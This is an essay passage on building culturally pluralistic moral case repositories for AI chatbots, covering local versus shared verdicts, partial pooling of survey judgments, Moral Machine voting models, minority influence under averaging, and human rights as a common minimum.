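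Local examples can steer a model. In *Self-Alignment*, Choenni and Shutova (2024) gave Llama 3 five American survey answers before asking it another survey question. Its answers moved closer to the American majority's on 73% of the questions where it had not consistently matched that majority. Examples that resembled the new question worked better than random ones. But the study compared giving American examples with giving none, so it doesn't show how much worse Canadian answers would have worked.

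### Which base applies?

Suppose a woman who grew up in Busan now lives in Toronto. She writes to a chatbot in English about her mother, who is still in Busan and wants to move in with her. Her location suggests using a Canadian case base, but her mother's suggests a Korean one, and the language of her message doesn't clearly favor either.

Questions involving travellers can be just as hard to assign to one local case base. *CultureConverse* (2026) includes a test scenario in which a Singaporean hosts a client from Linxia, a city in China. The AI has to work out that the client may belong to the Hui, a mostly Muslim people, and need halal food. A Singaporean case base might not mention Linxia, and a base of typical Chinese verdicts might not mention halal food.

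The best reply is that the case base should depend on where the situation takes place, not on the user's nationality. People seem to judge this way too. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States about situations in which someone's preference conflicted with a local custom. The country where the scene took place was a better predictor of whether participants chose the custom than their own country was. Going by location works well for table manners, where a guest can follow the hosts. It doesn't settle the question about the mother, because the spare room is in one country and most of the family is in another.

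Courts have similar problems when a couple marry in one country and divorce in another, and they have rules for choosing which country's law applies. A chatbot has the advantage that it can ask the woman whether she is more worried about her relatives in Busan or her own household in Toronto. Or it could explain how people in each place tend to see the matter. *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts* (2025) describes a lesson-planning system that similarly offered examples from several regions and let teachers choose the one that suited their class.

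Users who choose their own case base could pick whichever one tells them what they want to hear, but people already choose whom to ask for advice. It seems more dangerous for a model to guess the wrong base without the user knowing. *The Culture Within* (2026) reports an experiment in which prompts stated a norm and sometimes named a country. When the prompt contained both, two of the models followed the norm in 93% and 94% of their answers. The internal signal for going along with a norm was also largely the same whether the norm fitted the country or contradicted it. A model that has picked the wrong base might therefore apply it without any sign of a mismatch.

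### Minorities within a country

A national case base can serve some of the country's citizens badly. In the Re³Culture data, the average difference in values between groups of different age, gender, region or ethnicity within a culture was 0.306, compared with 0.354 between cultures. Small groups give noisy averages, which inflates the first figure more than the second, but the difference within cultures is still not trivial. Borah and colleagues also found that participants agreed with one another least about scenes set in their own country, perhaps because people see several versions of a custom they live with where outsiders see only one.

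One response is to build smaller bases. The developers interviewed for *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts* described differences between states, between regions of a state, and between dialects within a region. There is no natural place to stop dividing, and every division leaves fewer judgments in each base. An easier response is to record how opinion divides instead of only the majority verdict. A chatbot could then tell a user that about 60% of people in her country would expect her to take her mother in, which is more honest than telling her that her culture requires it.

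A separate case base for a minority creates another danger, because someone has to decide who belongs to that minority. The European Court of Human Rights ruled on a similar problem in 2018. According to Conflict of Laws' *Grand Chamber judgment*, a Greek man from the country's Muslim minority had left his whole estate to his wife, Ms Molla Sali, in a will drawn up under Greek civil law, but Greek courts applied Islamic inheritance law against his wishes. The European judges held unanimously that this was discrimination. As Law & Religion UK's *Sharia and inheritance in Western Thrace* (2018) summarises the judgment, members of a minority have a right to choose not to be treated as members.

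By the same reasoning, a chatbot shouldn't assign a user to a Muslim case base because of her name or neighbourhood. She should be able to choose that base and later leave it. Even then, her choice may not be entirely free. *On aims, means, and unintended consequences*, an analysis of the same case, warns that pressure from family and peers can push women in particular into accepting a minority's rules to their disadvantage. A private conversation with a chatbot may ease that pressure, provided her husband doesn't read it.

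### Control by the state or a dominant group

Whoever chooses the judges of a local base strongly influences its verdicts. For example, Chandrasekharan and Gilbert found eight kinds of Reddit comment that nearly all their programs would remove, one of which is criticism and abuse of the moderators. Chen and Zhang's experiment treated moderators' decisions as the correct answers, so a base built the same way could end up protecting the people in charge.

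Governments have stronger reasons to want such protection, and China's question banks already take their verdicts from an official list. OpenAI's *Our approach to localization* reports that governments consistently ask for "sovereign AI" they can build with the company. Many of them probably just want a chatbot that knows the school curriculum. But if a ministry can choose the raters for curriculum questions, it can also choose them for questions about divorce or protest.

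A dominant group's views can also take over a local case base without anyone intending it, especially if a developer saves money by having a language model play the local judges. In the Re³Culture tests, simulated participants varied less than real ones, and in nearly all the cultures they were closer to what people thought their community expected than to people's own values. They also matched adults under 45 better than older ones. In Singapore, they matched the Chinese, Malay and Indian communities better than smaller groups such as Eurasians.

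Defenders of local bases can answer that a shared repository has a control problem too, because it puts control in one place, probably the head office of an American company. Local bases at least divide control, and outsiders can check them. Suppose an official base records 90% approval for some verdict, and an independent survey of 200 randomly chosen residents finds 40%. The survey's margin of error is about seven points, so chance can't explain the gap. This check works only where builders publish the votes they collect and people can answer a survey without fear, which excludes some of the places where it would be most useful.

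### When local opinion is wrong

A local case base can record local opinion accurately and still give a bad verdict. In one scenario from *Whose Norms?*, a woman from the United States is visiting a home in Afghanistan and is about to go out with the family. She can cover her hair fully, as custom requires, or wear only a loose scarf. She could use an Afghan case base to learn what the family expects, and it might also help her judge what is safe. But it can't establish whether it is right to expect this of women. Borah and colleagues decline to treat their participants' answers as a gold standard of cultural correctness.

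Disagreement between societies doesn't show that each is right for itself. Suppose 70% of people in one country and 30% in another think the daughter may refuse her mother the spare room. These figures would fit any of three explanations. The second country may have no care homes, so that both majorities are right about the situation they have in mind. The circumstances may be the same, and one majority is mistaken. Or several ways of dividing family duties may be acceptable.

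Inferring "it is right here" from "most people here approve" requires assuming that majority approval makes an act right. Oddly, this would mean that anyone who campaigned against a popular custom was wrong until most people agreed with her. The assumption doesn't even support tolerance, since a majority might approve of forcing its customs on its neighbours.

A developer can defer to local opinion without assuming any of this. The better argument for deference is that the developer may be mistaken too, and that people who live with a custom usually know more about its burdens and benefits. For the spare room, that seems a good reason to give local verdicts a lot of weight. The reason is much weaker when the people who bear the burdens have little say in the verdict, as when men judge what wives may do or employers judge what they owe their servants. In such cases, a minimum standard of rights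 could overrule the local case base. The European court ruled similarly on religious law, holding that a person's beliefs can't amount to a waiver of certain rights if that would conflict with an important public interest.

The norms people report can also be stricter than what they would do themselves. Borah and colleagues asked participants both what they would do and what would be socially appropriate. In Brazil and India, people were more willing to follow their own preference than to call doing so appropriate, while in the United States and South Africa the reverse was true. The differences were modest, but a builder who asks only about appropriateness could enforce a norm that many raters wouldn't follow.

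### How many local judgments are enough?

Even a fair and well-run local case base may have too few judgments to be reliable. Suppose that 70% of people worldwide think the daughter may refuse, and that the share varies between countries with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. In one country, 20 randomly chosen people have judged the case, and ten of them, or 50%, think she may refuse. Another sample of 20 could easily have given 40% or 60%.

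*Partial pooling* combines the two sources and gives the local one more weight as it grows:

estimate = *w* × local share + (1 − *w*) × worldwide share, where *w* = *n* / (*n* + σ²/τ²).

Here *n* is the number of local judgments, and τ is the standard deviation between countries, 0.10. The variance of a single yes-or-no judgment, σ², is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 when opinion is evenly split. The ratio σ²/τ² is therefore 0.25 / 0.01 = 25, and

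*w* = 20 / (20 + 25) = 0.44, so the estimate is 0.44 × 50% + 0.56 × 70% ≈ 61%.

With 200 judgments and the same 50% approval, *w* rises to 0.89 and the estimate falls to about 52%. Using a fully local case base is equivalent to always setting *w* to 1, as if countries varied without limit, while using a fully shared one is equivalent to always setting it to 0, as if they didn't vary at all.

Under the same assumptions, the typical error of the shared figure across many countries is always about ten points, because that is how much countries vary.

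| Local judgments | Estimate if 50% of them approve | Typical error, local only | Typical error, partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 22 points | 9 points |
| 20 | 61% | 11 points | 7 points |
| 100 | 54% | 5 points | 4 points |
| 200 | 52% | 4 points | 3 points |

With fewer than 25 judgments, the worldwide figure estimates local opinion better than the local figure does. With 200 or more, pooling makes little difference. The table uses the variance for an even split throughout, which slightly overstates the noise where opinion is one-sided.

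The break-even point depends on how much countries differ about the case. If the standard deviation between them, τ, were 25 points, as it might be for a divisive question about divorce, σ²/τ² would be only 4. Twenty judgments would then get a weight of 0.83 and bring the estimate to 53%. If τ were three points, the same 20 judgments would barely move the estimate from 70%. A builder can estimate τ from countries with plenty of data instead of deciding in advance which subjects are local.

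But pooling creates a political problem. Suppose only 45% of people in a country approve of an act, so the majority verdict there is "wrong". Even if the local sample shows the same 45%, the pooled estimate stays above 50% until the country has 100 judgments. Until then, the system gives the verdict that most people there reject. This will happen most often to communities with little data, which are often the ones that existing collections neglected. A builder can reduce the problem by pooling a community with similar ones instead of the whole world, or by treating any estimate close to 50% as undecided.

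The formula also assumes that the local judges are a random sample. If they are all students who read English, adding more of them won't correct the bias, and the formula will give their biased verdict more weight as their number grows. Collecting enough judgments for every case would also be expensive. With 1,000 cases and 100 countries, 200 judgments per case in each country would total 20 million, about half as many as the Moral Machine collected for a single kind of dilemma.

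### Learning from related cases

A more elaborate version of partial pooling can manage with less data, because it learns how verdicts on different cases go together. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, built one for the Moral Machine. Their model gives each player a set of weights for features such as being young, being a doctor or crossing on a red light. It adds up the weights of everyone saved by each option. If *U* is the total for swerving minus the total for staying on course, then

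P(swerve) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*U*)).

Suppose a player gives a child a weight of 1.0 and an adult 0.6. If swerving would save one child and staying would save one adult, *U* is 0.4 and the player swerves about 60% of the time.

The model is *hierarchical* because it treats each player's weights as a draw from a bell curve for the player's group. The group's average weights have the same role as the worldwide share in the formula above, so a player who has made few decisions gets an estimate close to that average. *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation* (2026) describes the same behaviour in models of shoppers, whose estimated tastes revert to the population's average when they have bought little. Kim and colleagues' model also estimates which weights are correlated. If people who care more about infants also tend to care more about pregnant women, one decision about an infant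 provides some information about both weights.

To test their hierarchical model, Kim and colleagues used each player's first eight decisions to predict the other five. The model's predictions steadily improved as they increased the number of players from 4 to 128. A version that treated every player separately didn't improve, because it couldn't use one player's decisions to help predict another's. The hierarchical model also predicted better than versions that gave everyone the same weights.

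This is good evidence for pooling individuals within a group, but not yet for pooling countries. Kim and colleagues fitted the model to 99 players from Denmark as an illustration, but their prediction test drew players from the whole website and treated them as one group. A builder could add a third level, with each country's average weights drawn from a worldwide bell curve. That would move extreme results from places with few players, such as Guernsey, toward the worldwide average and leave the estimates for large countries almost unchanged.

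A few dozen judgments on related family cases could help estimate a country's verdict on a version of the mother's case that nobody there has judged, as long as the model's features include the facts that matter to people there.

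## Can one shared repository serve the whole world?

Users everywhere could probably share one collection of situations, but they could not share a single verdict on each one. People with very different beliefs often agree about what to do in a particular case, which makes sharing more realistic. Where they disagree, the builder has to decide how much each group's votes count, and that decision alone can reverse the verdict. Some designs avoid part of this problem by sharing only the situations, or only a minimum standard, and leaving the other verdicts to local people.

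### Agreement without shared reasons

In the 1970s, the United States Congress set up a commission on the ethics of experiments on people. Five of its eleven members were scientists, and the other six included lawyers and theologians. They had to decide, among other things, when young children and prisoners could take part in research. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who worked with the commission, recalled in *Equity and Principles* (1982) that the members came close to agreement on almost every recommendation, although onlookers had expected endless quarrels. The commission took one difficult kind of case at a time and compared it with easier ones. The members quarreled only when they gave their reasons. Catholics appealed to Catholic principles and humanists to humanist ones, and they were all surer of the shared judgment than of the principles that supposedly justified it.

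Toulmin and Albert Jonsen, one of the commissioners, later defended this way of working in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). They argued that moral understanding rests mainly on clear examples, such as cases of cruelty, kindness or lying that even a small child recognises. Casuistry settles a hard case by comparing it with such examples.

In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls the results of this kind of reasoning "incompletely theorized agreements". For instance, people may all want to protect endangered species, though some care about nature itself, some about stable ecosystems and some about future medicines. Judges who disagree about the theory still have to decide who wins, and Sunstein thinks it is better for them to give the narrowest reason that settles the case. The losing side then gives up "a decision, but not the world", because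 the court hasn't rejected that side's deepest beliefs.

This is an attractive model for a worldwide repository. A Confucian and a libertarian might both condemn a son who takes his mother's savings and then locks her out of the house. The Confucian would say that he failed in his duty as a son, and the libertarian would say that he stole. The repository's compilers could record "wrong" without choosing between these reasons.

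Sunstein adds that agreement doesn't make an outcome right. His main example is a US commission that wrote guidelines for criminal sentences. Its seven members couldn't agree on what punishment is for, so they started from the average sentences judges had given. This allowed them to finish the guidelines, but Sunstein notes that it may also have carried over judgments based on ignorance or prejudice. A builder who fills a repository with existing verdicts takes the same risk.

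### Did the world agree on human rights this way?

The best-known international example comes from the French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain. While the United Nations was drafting its Universal Declaration of Human Rights, adopted in 1948, its cultural agency UNESCO asked thinkers around the world for their views on human rights. In his introduction to the published replies, Maritain reported that people with violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights, on condition that nobody asked them why.

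The anecdote is weak evidence of worldwide agreement. The historian Samuel Moyn, in *On the champions of human rights*, notes that Maritain was not directly involved in making the Declaration. The anthropologist Mark Goodale, in *Introduction for Letters to the Contrary*, searched the archives and found it implausible that UNESCO's survey showed human rights to be universal. The 1949 volume contained 30 responses. Goodale found 22 more, along with letters from people who had refused to take part, some because they objected to the project. Morris Ernst, a co-founder of the American Civil Liberties Union, wrote that the time for general resolutions about liberty was over.

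Maritain's story also describes a different kind of agreement from the one a case repository needs. Sunstein distinguishes agreeing on a case without agreeing on the principle from agreeing on a principle without agreeing on what it requires. People know that murder is wrong, he writes, but disagree about abortion. New constitutions often depend on agreement about principles, and so does a declaration of rights. If Maritain was right, the world could share a list of principles and still disagree about particular cases.

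### The critics of case reasoning

Several philosophers have objected that case reasoning depends on a shared culture for its certainty. Tristram Engelhardt, best known for *The Foundations of Bioethics* (1986), pointed out that the old Catholic casuists worked within one church, which supplied both the moral teaching and the authority to settle disputes. In a modern society, many people meet as "moral strangers" who share neither. John Arras, in *Getting Down to Cases* (1991), worried that the method makes it hard to criticise a community's settled opinions, because it starts from them. Loretta Kopelman, in *Case Method and Casuistry* (1994), argued that bias can enter whenever someone selects, describes or compares cases, because they must already have some general view of what is relevant.

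Toulmin's own history of Roman law supports the critics. For about three hundred years, Rome's priests settled disputes without citing any rules. Toulmin explains that this worked because early Rome was small and fairly homogeneous, and its citizens trusted the priests. Rules came later, partly because Rome acquired an empire and had to reconcile its own law with the customs of the peoples it ruled. A worldwide repository is much more like the empire than early Rome, because it too would serve peoples with different customs.

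The research commission is a weak counterexample. Its members differed in religion and profession, but unlike online raters, they served one country's legislature and spent years talking to one another. The US National Academies also describe the commission's work differently from Toulmin, saying that its recommendations rested on general principles, which it set out in its Belmont Report. Both accounts could be true. The members may have agreed on the cases and on fairly broad principles, such as respect for persons, while disagreeing about whether those principles came from God or from reason.

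Defenders of casuistry can reply that a builder should compare each hard case with several clear ones that support different conclusions. The mother's case resembles both abandoning a helpless relative and refusing to let an adult run your life. Comparing it with both makes it harder to bias the conclusion through the choice of example, but only if people in more than one society find the examples clear.

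The critics are probably right about the hardest cases but too pessimistic about the rest. In the surveys described earlier, people with different religions and laws still ranked many acts in much the same order. A builder could test for agreement by showing each case to people in many societies, without asking for reasons, and giving it a shared verdict only if a large majority in every society chose the same answer.

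### Caputo's proposal for AI

Caputo, who now works with the team that proposed case repositories, applies Sunstein's idea to AI but thinks the current way of building repositories undermines it. Experts decide which features of a case will vary before the public sees any variations, so groups not represented among the experts have no say in which features count as relevant.

In his alternative, members of the public first choose principles at whatever level they like. A language model then writes cases that test those principles, and people who chose different principles judge the same case. If they give the same answer, the builder has found an incompletely theorized agreement, which could go into a shared repository. Cases that divide them would have to be handled another way. Nobody seems to have tried this yet.

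Caputo also warns that many ways of consulting the public amount to majority rule. In one of Anthropic's experiments, about 1,000 people voted on statements about how an AI should behave, and the company trained a model on the resulting 75 principles. The voters fell into two groups with different opinions, and the minority's distinctive views were left out of the final document. The groups disagreed, among other things, about whether AI should put the common good before individual preferences. This resembles the disagreement about the spare room, though it arose among participants in a single experiment.

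### No neutral way to count votes

Suppose that 70% of people in society A think the daughter may refuse her mother the spare room, and 30% of people in society B do. If *w* is the weight of A's votes, the overall approval is

approval = *w* × 70% + (1 − *w*) × 30%.

| How the builder counts | Weight of A | Approval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All contributors equally, when 80% of them come from A | 0.80 | 62% | Acceptable |
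| Both societies equally | 0.50 | 50% | Tie |
| By population, when 80% of people live in B | 0.20 | 38% | Wrong |
| All countries equally, after A splits into two | 0.67 | 57% | Acceptable |

Nobody changes their mind anywhere in this table. In the last row, a new border is enough to turn a tie into a verdict.

Counting all contributors equally is simple, but the result depends heavily on who happened to find the website. Counting countries equally protects small nations, but it gives one Icelander as much influence as more than 3,000 Indians. Weighting by population treats people as equals, but India and China alone supply over a third of the votes, and a small country's view has almost no effect. A builder who says that the repository simply reflects "what people think" has chosen one of these methods, perhaps without noticing.

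The choice of method hardly matters when societies agree. If approval were 90% in society A and 80% in society B, every method would give a figure between 80% and 90%. Pooling votes is therefore fairly safe for easy cases and least defensible for hard ones, where a chatbot's users are most likely to want guidance.

### A voting system for self-driving cars

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built a working system of this kind from 18,254,285 choices made by 1,303,778 Moral Machine players, whom they call voters. The system describes each outcome of an accident with 23 numbers, such as how many girls or elderly men would die. As in Kim and colleagues' model, each voter gives each of these numbers a weight, and the weighted numbers add up to a score for the outcome.

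The program then averages all the voters' weights in advance, because a car with failed brakes has no time to run 1.3 million models. In a real emergency, the car would use these averages to score each possible outcome and choose the one with the highest score. Noothigattu and colleagues meant the system only for situations where every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law gives no answer.

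They also proved that, under their assumptions, many common voting rules would select the same outcome, so a builder doesn't have to choose between them. The builder still has to decide who gets to vote, which is a larger source of arbitrariness. The system averages over voters regardless of country, as in the first row of the table.

Noothigattu and colleagues checked the averaged model by comparing its choices with a simulated election among the voters' individual models. The two agreed 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. This shows that averaging loses little information, but not that the individual models were right about the voters. In a test with artificial voters, the system found the right winner 84.3% of the time when each voter had made 30 choices. The real voters had made only about 14 each. Averaging over so many people should cancel much of the random error,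 as Noothigattu and colleagues expect, but it would not correct for having too many voters from some countries.

Averaging weights can also overrule a majority. Suppose that for 60% of voters the weights slightly favour staying on course, with a total of −0.2 for swerving, while for the other 40% they favour swerving by 0.5. The average is

0.6 × (−0.2) + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.08,

so the car swerves. Some people may welcome a system that counts strength of feeling. But a large weight in this system mostly means that someone chose very consistently, which isn't quite the same thing.

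### What averaging does to a minority

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied what happens when the population consists of two groups whose members all agree among themselves. Each group has a set of weights, which can be drawn as an arrow, and both arrows have the same length. The larger the angle φ between the arrows, the more often the groups disagree. If the minority makes up a share α of the population, their model implies that it gets its way in this share of the disputed cases:

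(1 / φ) × arctan[ α sin φ / (1 − α + α cos φ) ].

For a minority of 20%, the formula gives the following results.

| Angle between the groups | Share of all cases in dispute | Share of disputed cases the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 19.6% |
| 90° | 50% | 15.6% |
| 150° | 83% | 6.0% |

A minority with slightly unusual views gets nearly its proportional share of influence, but one that disagrees about almost everything gets far less. In a worldwide repository, the societies with the most distinctive morals would therefore have the least influence relative to their population.

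The minority does even worse if the groups can exaggerate their preferences, because the majority can always cancel out whatever the minority reports. Feffer and colleagues prove that in any stable outcome, where neither group could gain by changing its report, the majority wins every disputed case, though sometimes no stable outcome exists. Voters on a website are unlikely to coordinate this well, but a government or a campaign group might.

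Averaging gives a minority more influence than recording the majority verdict on each case separately, as many repositories do. Under that method, a united minority of 20% would win nothing. Feffer and colleagues also consider letting a randomly chosen person decide each case. This would give the minority its full 20% share of the decisions and leave nobody a reason to lie, but it would also make life-or-death decisions depend partly on luck.

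Self-driving cars on the same road arguably need a common policy, so some people's moral views have to be overruled. But a chatbot can give two daughters different answers in private, which removes most of the conflict between majority and minority views.

### Shared situations with separate verdicts

*Pluralistic alignment* is the project of building AI that serves people with different values instead of one average person. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) describes three versions. A model can present a range of reasonable answers, adopt a particular outlook on request, or give answers in the same proportions as a population would. The third is useful for simulating a survey but of little help to a daughter who wants advice, because whether the model tells her she may refuse would depend on chance.

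A repository can support the second version by using the same situations for every group and storing each group's verdicts separately. Feng and colleagues say one benefit of their method is that it can move between communities, since new people can always rate the same cases. UniMoral already works this way, with one set of situations and verdicts in six languages, but all of its situations were originally in English. To avoid that, every community would have to contribute situations as well as verdicts.

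This needn't be impossibly expensive. If 100 communities each contributed 50 situations and each community collected 200 judgments on all of them, the total would be

5,000 × 100 × 200 = 100 million judgments.

If 200 people judged each situation in the community it came from, and 50 people judged it in each of four other communities, each situation would have 400 judgments, and 5,000 situations would have 2 million. Partial pooling, which uses data from all the communities to improve the estimate for each one, could fill in many of the missing judgments. People tend to judge distant wrongs more leniently, so the other communities should read a version set in their own country.

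For the mother's case, this repository would record 70% approval in A and 30% in B. A user in A would hear that refusing is acceptable, and a user in B would hear that most people there would expect her to take her mother in. The woman from Busan who lives in Toronto would still have to choose a group or ask about both.

The builder should keep the individual votes as well as each group's verdict. A pooled figure of 62% doesn't show whether one society approved and another did not, but anyone with the votes can recount them under a different rule. The votes could also reveal groups that don't follow borders. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest replacing their single average with a few different models, and the two groups in Anthropic's experiment were based on how people voted, regardless of their backgrounds. Such groups might predict a user's view better than her nationality does, but she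 would have to answer some questions before the system could place her in one.

Caputo mentions a related method, *jury learning*, as a possible remedy for majority rule. The developer sets the weighting explicitly by deciding which kinds of people sit on an imaginary jury and in what numbers, and a model predicts how each would vote. Outsiders can then see the developer's choice and object to it, although it still isn't neutral.

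### Human rights as a common minimum

Local verdicts can be harmful, so many people will want to limit them. A builder could set a minimum standard for all countries and let local verdicts decide everything above it. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest something similar for self-driving cars: legal or ethical principles would decide the cases they cover, and a vote would decide the rest. Caputo wants higher-level principles that protect minorities even against a majority, although he says it isn't clear how to build them into a model.

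Human rights are the obvious candidate for a shared minimum. Anthropic drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in its 2023 constitution for Claude. Iason Gabriel, in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), considers whether people from different traditions could agree on human rights while justifying them differently. Vinodkumar Prabhakaran and colleagues, in *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (2022), add that rights direct attention to the people an AI system might harm and are already established in international law.

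The European Court of Human Rights has worked in roughly this way for decades. It gives governments some freedom to apply rights differently, called a "margin of appreciation", and usually gives them more where European countries disagree. In 2011, it let Italy keep crucifixes in state classrooms. But in 1981, it ruled against a Northern Irish law that criminalised sex between men, although many people there supported the law. Critics complain that the margin is unpredictable and can favour national majorities. A model applying the same idea to millions of conversations would probably be harder to predict, because it wouldn't have to publish its reasons.

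A minimum like the Universal Declaration leaves much open, including, in the mother's case, whether the daughter must give her a room. But the minimum would matter if most people in B thought that the daughter had to give up her job to care for her mother, while her brother could keep his because he is a man. A system with a rule against sex discrimination could warn her that her relatives will expect her to give up her job, but it shouldn't tell her that she owes it to them.

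Even here, someone has to decide that the case concerns discrimination rather than an ordinary division of family work. Sunstein observes that when lawmakers agree only on a vague standard, such as "reasonable" regulation, they leave the real decisions to officials who took no part in the agreement. A vague list of rights would leave those decisions to the developer or the model. One solution is to illustrate the minimum with shared cases that people from many societies have judged.

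### Are human rights Western?

This objection is older than the Declaration. Goodale recounts that in 1947 the American Anthropological Association published a statement, drafted by Melville Herskovits, that questioned whether rights could be universal given the diversity of cultures. Many critics on the left at the time thought human rights were a relic of the American and French revolutions and served capitalism. In the 1990s, the Singaporean ambassador Bilahari Kausikan argued that the extent of people's rights depends on their history. Aryeh Neier, a founder of Human Rights Watch, accepted that cultures interpret rights differently, but dismissed the rest of the argument as a defence of authoritarian rule.

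Defenders point out that some of the Declaration's drafters came from outside the West. The Chinese philosopher P. C. Chang and the Lebanese diplomat Charles Malik had leading roles, and the Indian delegate Hansa Mehta helped change "all men" to "all human beings" in the first article. The Declaration passed by 48 votes to none with eight abstentions, though much of Africa and Asia was under colonial rule and had no vote. Since then, more than 170 states have joined the main treaty on civil and political rights, which is better evidence of what governments will sign than of what their citizens believe.

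An idea's origin doesn't settle whether it is right. A woman who wants to choose her own husband still has a case even though diplomats wrote down that right in New York and Paris. She may also be a better guide to her society than the official who calls her wish foreign.

But the origin does give a builder reason to check what the list leaves out. The Universal Declaration mentions duties only in general terms, while the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, adopted in 1981, gives individuals a duty to respect their parents and to maintain them when in need. A minimum based on the African Charter would imply that the daughter owes her frail mother some support, though not necessarily the spare room. Both documents are human rights law, so a builder who settles on human rights still has to decide which version to use as the minimum.

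### Reporting the disagreement

The AI could also tell the user how people's opinions differ. In the mother's case, it might say that most people in A think she may refuse, that most people in B think she shouldn't, and that people in both places worry about who will help her mother on the stairs. It could then ask what matters most to her. This approach is the first of Sorensen and colleagues' three versions.

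Reporting doesn't remove the problem of weighting. Listing A and B side by side treats them as equals even if B has four times as many people, and listing only two societies leaves out the rest. The figures are also only as accurate as the samples they come from. A user in B who learns that 70% of people disapprove may feel pressure to give in, when the true figure might be anywhere from 60% to 80%. And some questions shouldn't be presented as matters of opinion. If a man asks whether he may lock his wife in the house, the AI shouldn't reply that views differ.

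This suggests an order for combining the designs. The system would first check a case against the minimum, then use a shared verdict if people in many societies agree on the case, or report the disagreement if they don't. Local verdicts would help it explain what the people around the user are likely to think. Nobody seems to have built and tested such a system. Its weakest point is probably the first step, because a mistake there would override everyone's votes.

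Reporting also works only when the AI gives advice. A system that allocates a city's home-care hours has to decide whether a daughter with a spare room counts as available help, and it can't just summarize opinions. The builder of such a system can at least let the people affected make the rule. Noothigattu and some of the same colleagues helped adapt their voting method for 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff. Many answered up to 100 questions each, and the models built from their answers predicted their choices about 90% of the time.
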